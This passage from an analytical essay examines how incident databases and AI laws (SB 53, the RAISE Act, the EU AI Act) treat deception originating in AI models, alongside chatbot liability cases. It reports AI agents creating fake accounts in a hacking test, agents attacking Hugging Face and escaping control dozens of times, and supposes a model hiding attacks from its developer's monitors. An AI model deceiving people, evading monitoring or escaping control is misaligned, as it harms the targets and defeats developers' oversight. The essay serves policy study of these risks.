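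New York's RAISE Act uses the same four-part definition (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). An earlier version depended on large-scale harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for frontier AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act instead defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to one of several harms. The definition, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, doesn't mention deception. The table applies all three laws to the fake accounts that Claude Mythos 5 made during AISI's hacking test in July 2026. The last column is an interpretation, not a regulator's decision.

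| Law | Relevant trigger | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Would the fake accounts qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A model deceives its developer, under the four conditions | 15 days after discovery | In force | Probably not; the targets were outside maintainers |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably not, for the same reason |
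| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems, depending on the harm | Partly postponed | Probably not; a maintainer refused the code, and no such harm is known |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. In November, New York's attorney general announced an AI unit to enforce the state's law, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

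The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Reporting duties for high-risk systems will probably have little practical effect before those dates. Mengesha and colleagues explain that providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The postponement does not seem to affect that duty.

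One of the best-documented cases of model-originated deception would therefore probably fall outside all three laws. If Mythos 5 had instead hidden an attack from Anthropic's own monitors during routine work inside the company, the two state laws might apply, provided the behaviour demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk, but the EU definition would still require serious harm. If the malicious code had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the EU definition could apply even if a criminal had ordered the attack.

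Developers also make the first judgement about what happened. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. California requires the same four items, and neither state requires developers to report who or what originated a deception. Reports to both states are exempt from public records laws, but the states will publish anonymised summaries, starting by January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. If a developer mistook a model's deception for a software fault, it might not file a report, and outside researchers could hardly correct the mistake without knowing about the incident.

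### Responsibility for a chatbot's words

In court, a company may gain from attributing a false statement to its AI system. Air Canada tried this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out refunds for completed travel.

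Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a "remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, found it liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

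The chatbot's false answer in Moffatt v. Air Canada is best coded as "error", because nothing suggests that it served a goal. The tribunal did not need to find a deceiver to hold the airline responsible. If it had accepted the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, Moffatt would have had nobody to claim from. The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows why coders should record origin separately from legal responsibility.

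Later American rulings have been more mixed. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and OpenAI had warned users about errors. Walters also failed to show that the company was at fault, which defamation requires in addition to a false statement.

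In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her son's suicide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed if they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. That distinction resembles the one between a product's design and a model's output, but the judge did not rule on who deceived whom. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial tested the theory.

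In a newer lawsuit over the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the California Attorney General disputes the common description of AI agents as having gone rogue. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue systems and blames OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

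The same complaint describes the models as unpredictable and often deceptive. These claims are compatible because a model can originate a deception while its developer's choices contribute to it. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which would be a separate deception by the company, regardless of what the agents did.

California seeks court orders, restitution and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The allegations have not yet been ruled on. OpenAI replied that it is working on misaligned model activity and that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to the summary in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If every lab has the problem, that is some evidence that models tend to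 behave this way, but it doesn't excuse a company from taking precautions against a known tendency.

### Incident counts in policy arguments

To support its case, the complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The figure is good evidence that the Hugging Face attack was not a one-off. It doesn't show how often tests go wrong, because the complaint's introduction does not give the number of tests. It also doesn't show how many of the 80 involved deception, which matters legally. Under SB 53, loss of control is reportable in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt, a report is probably mandatory only under the deception clause, so a developer's decision to call an escape "deceptive" or "a malfunction" could determine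 whether the state learns of it.

Li and colleagues use their count of malicious use to argue for prioritizing non-technical measures, including public education and careful regulation. They also use it to call for closer scrutiny of the open-source models behind tools for making sexual images of people without consent.

The main ranking would stay the same even if a third of the 198 incidents coded as malicious use were really hallucinations, because malicious use would still lead by 132 to 122. Missing incidents are a bigger problem. False reports by agents seldom reach the databases, so a policymaker who reads only the headline result could conclude that deception by models needs little attention. The counts also don't measure whether a proposed remedy works. Education is meant partly to reduce improper use, such as filing unchecked citations. Improper use accounts for only 23 incidents,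 but education may still be worthwhile, depending on its cost and effect.

The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the 2026 *World Disasters Report* and TIME have described incident trends using results from its tracker, which labels incidents automatically. Humans checked the tracker's causal labels on only ten incidents, which is weak support for any claim about who causes AI harm. Still, these citations don't show that anyone changed a budget or a law because of the figures.

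SB 53 is some evidence that incident databases don't strongly influence legislation. Its legislative findings cite an expert working group's report and testimony at hearings, and they mention both malicious use and loss of control, but they contain no incident counts. Legislators may have seen counts elsewhere, but nothing in the text suggests that a database persuaded them to include the deception clause.

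No published study seems to have traced a change in funding or law to a wrong origin code. The documented effects are more modest. Some labels are misleading, as when the AIID filed Wongbandue's death under overreliance, and people outside the databases cite totals built from such labels. These totals could plausibly shift priorities next. In interviews with Mengesha and colleagues, AI safety practitioners in government, industry, universities and civil society consistently wanted to know which harms were increasing.

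To demonstrate such a shift, a researcher would need to find a decision that relied on a particular count, then recode the same incidents and get a different count. The decision-makers' documents would also have to show that the count influenced the decision, because a funder may choose a priority first and look for a statistic afterwards.

### If the harm is the same

Some people would say that origin deserves less attention than harm. Someone who loses their savings to a chatbot's lie is no better off than someone who loses them to a fraudster, and a call-back from the bank could stop either payment. Finding the origin takes time and often fails, whereas the loss is usually clear. Under the EU's definition, for example, a regulator can act on a death without first deciding whether a person or a model caused a false belief.

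The incident data partly support this view. Li and colleagues note that false citations reach a court only when a system invents them and a lawyer doesn't check them, so preventing either failure would prevent the harm. Mengesha and colleagues' method can also show that a harm is growing faster than people's exposure to it without identifying who or what was deceptive.

Harm is a sensible basis for deciding which problem to tackle first, but a poorer guide to the remedy. When both exposure and harm per exposure are rising, Mengesha and colleagues themselves recommend investigating the causes. If companion apps were misleading more people about medical care, a regulator would need to know whether to pursue fraudsters who create fake doctor characters, require changes to a model, or stop platforms from presenting characters as professionals.

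Waiting for harm also means ignoring useful warnings. The fake accounts in AISI's test failed to get malicious code accepted, but they revealed a tendency toward deception that could succeed elsewhere. A harm-only rule works especially badly when a model deceives a developer, because a model that defeats its monitoring may also hide the evidence of harm. California's clause allows for this by covering some deception before anyone is hurt.

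If a database has limited staff, they could rank cases by actual and potential harm, then investigate origin where the answer would change the remedy. "Undetermined" may be good enough for an attempted bank fraud that a call-back would stop whether a human or a model was behind it. If a chatbot tells patients it is a doctor, the system prompt is worth finding because it could show whether someone instructed the chatbot to say so.
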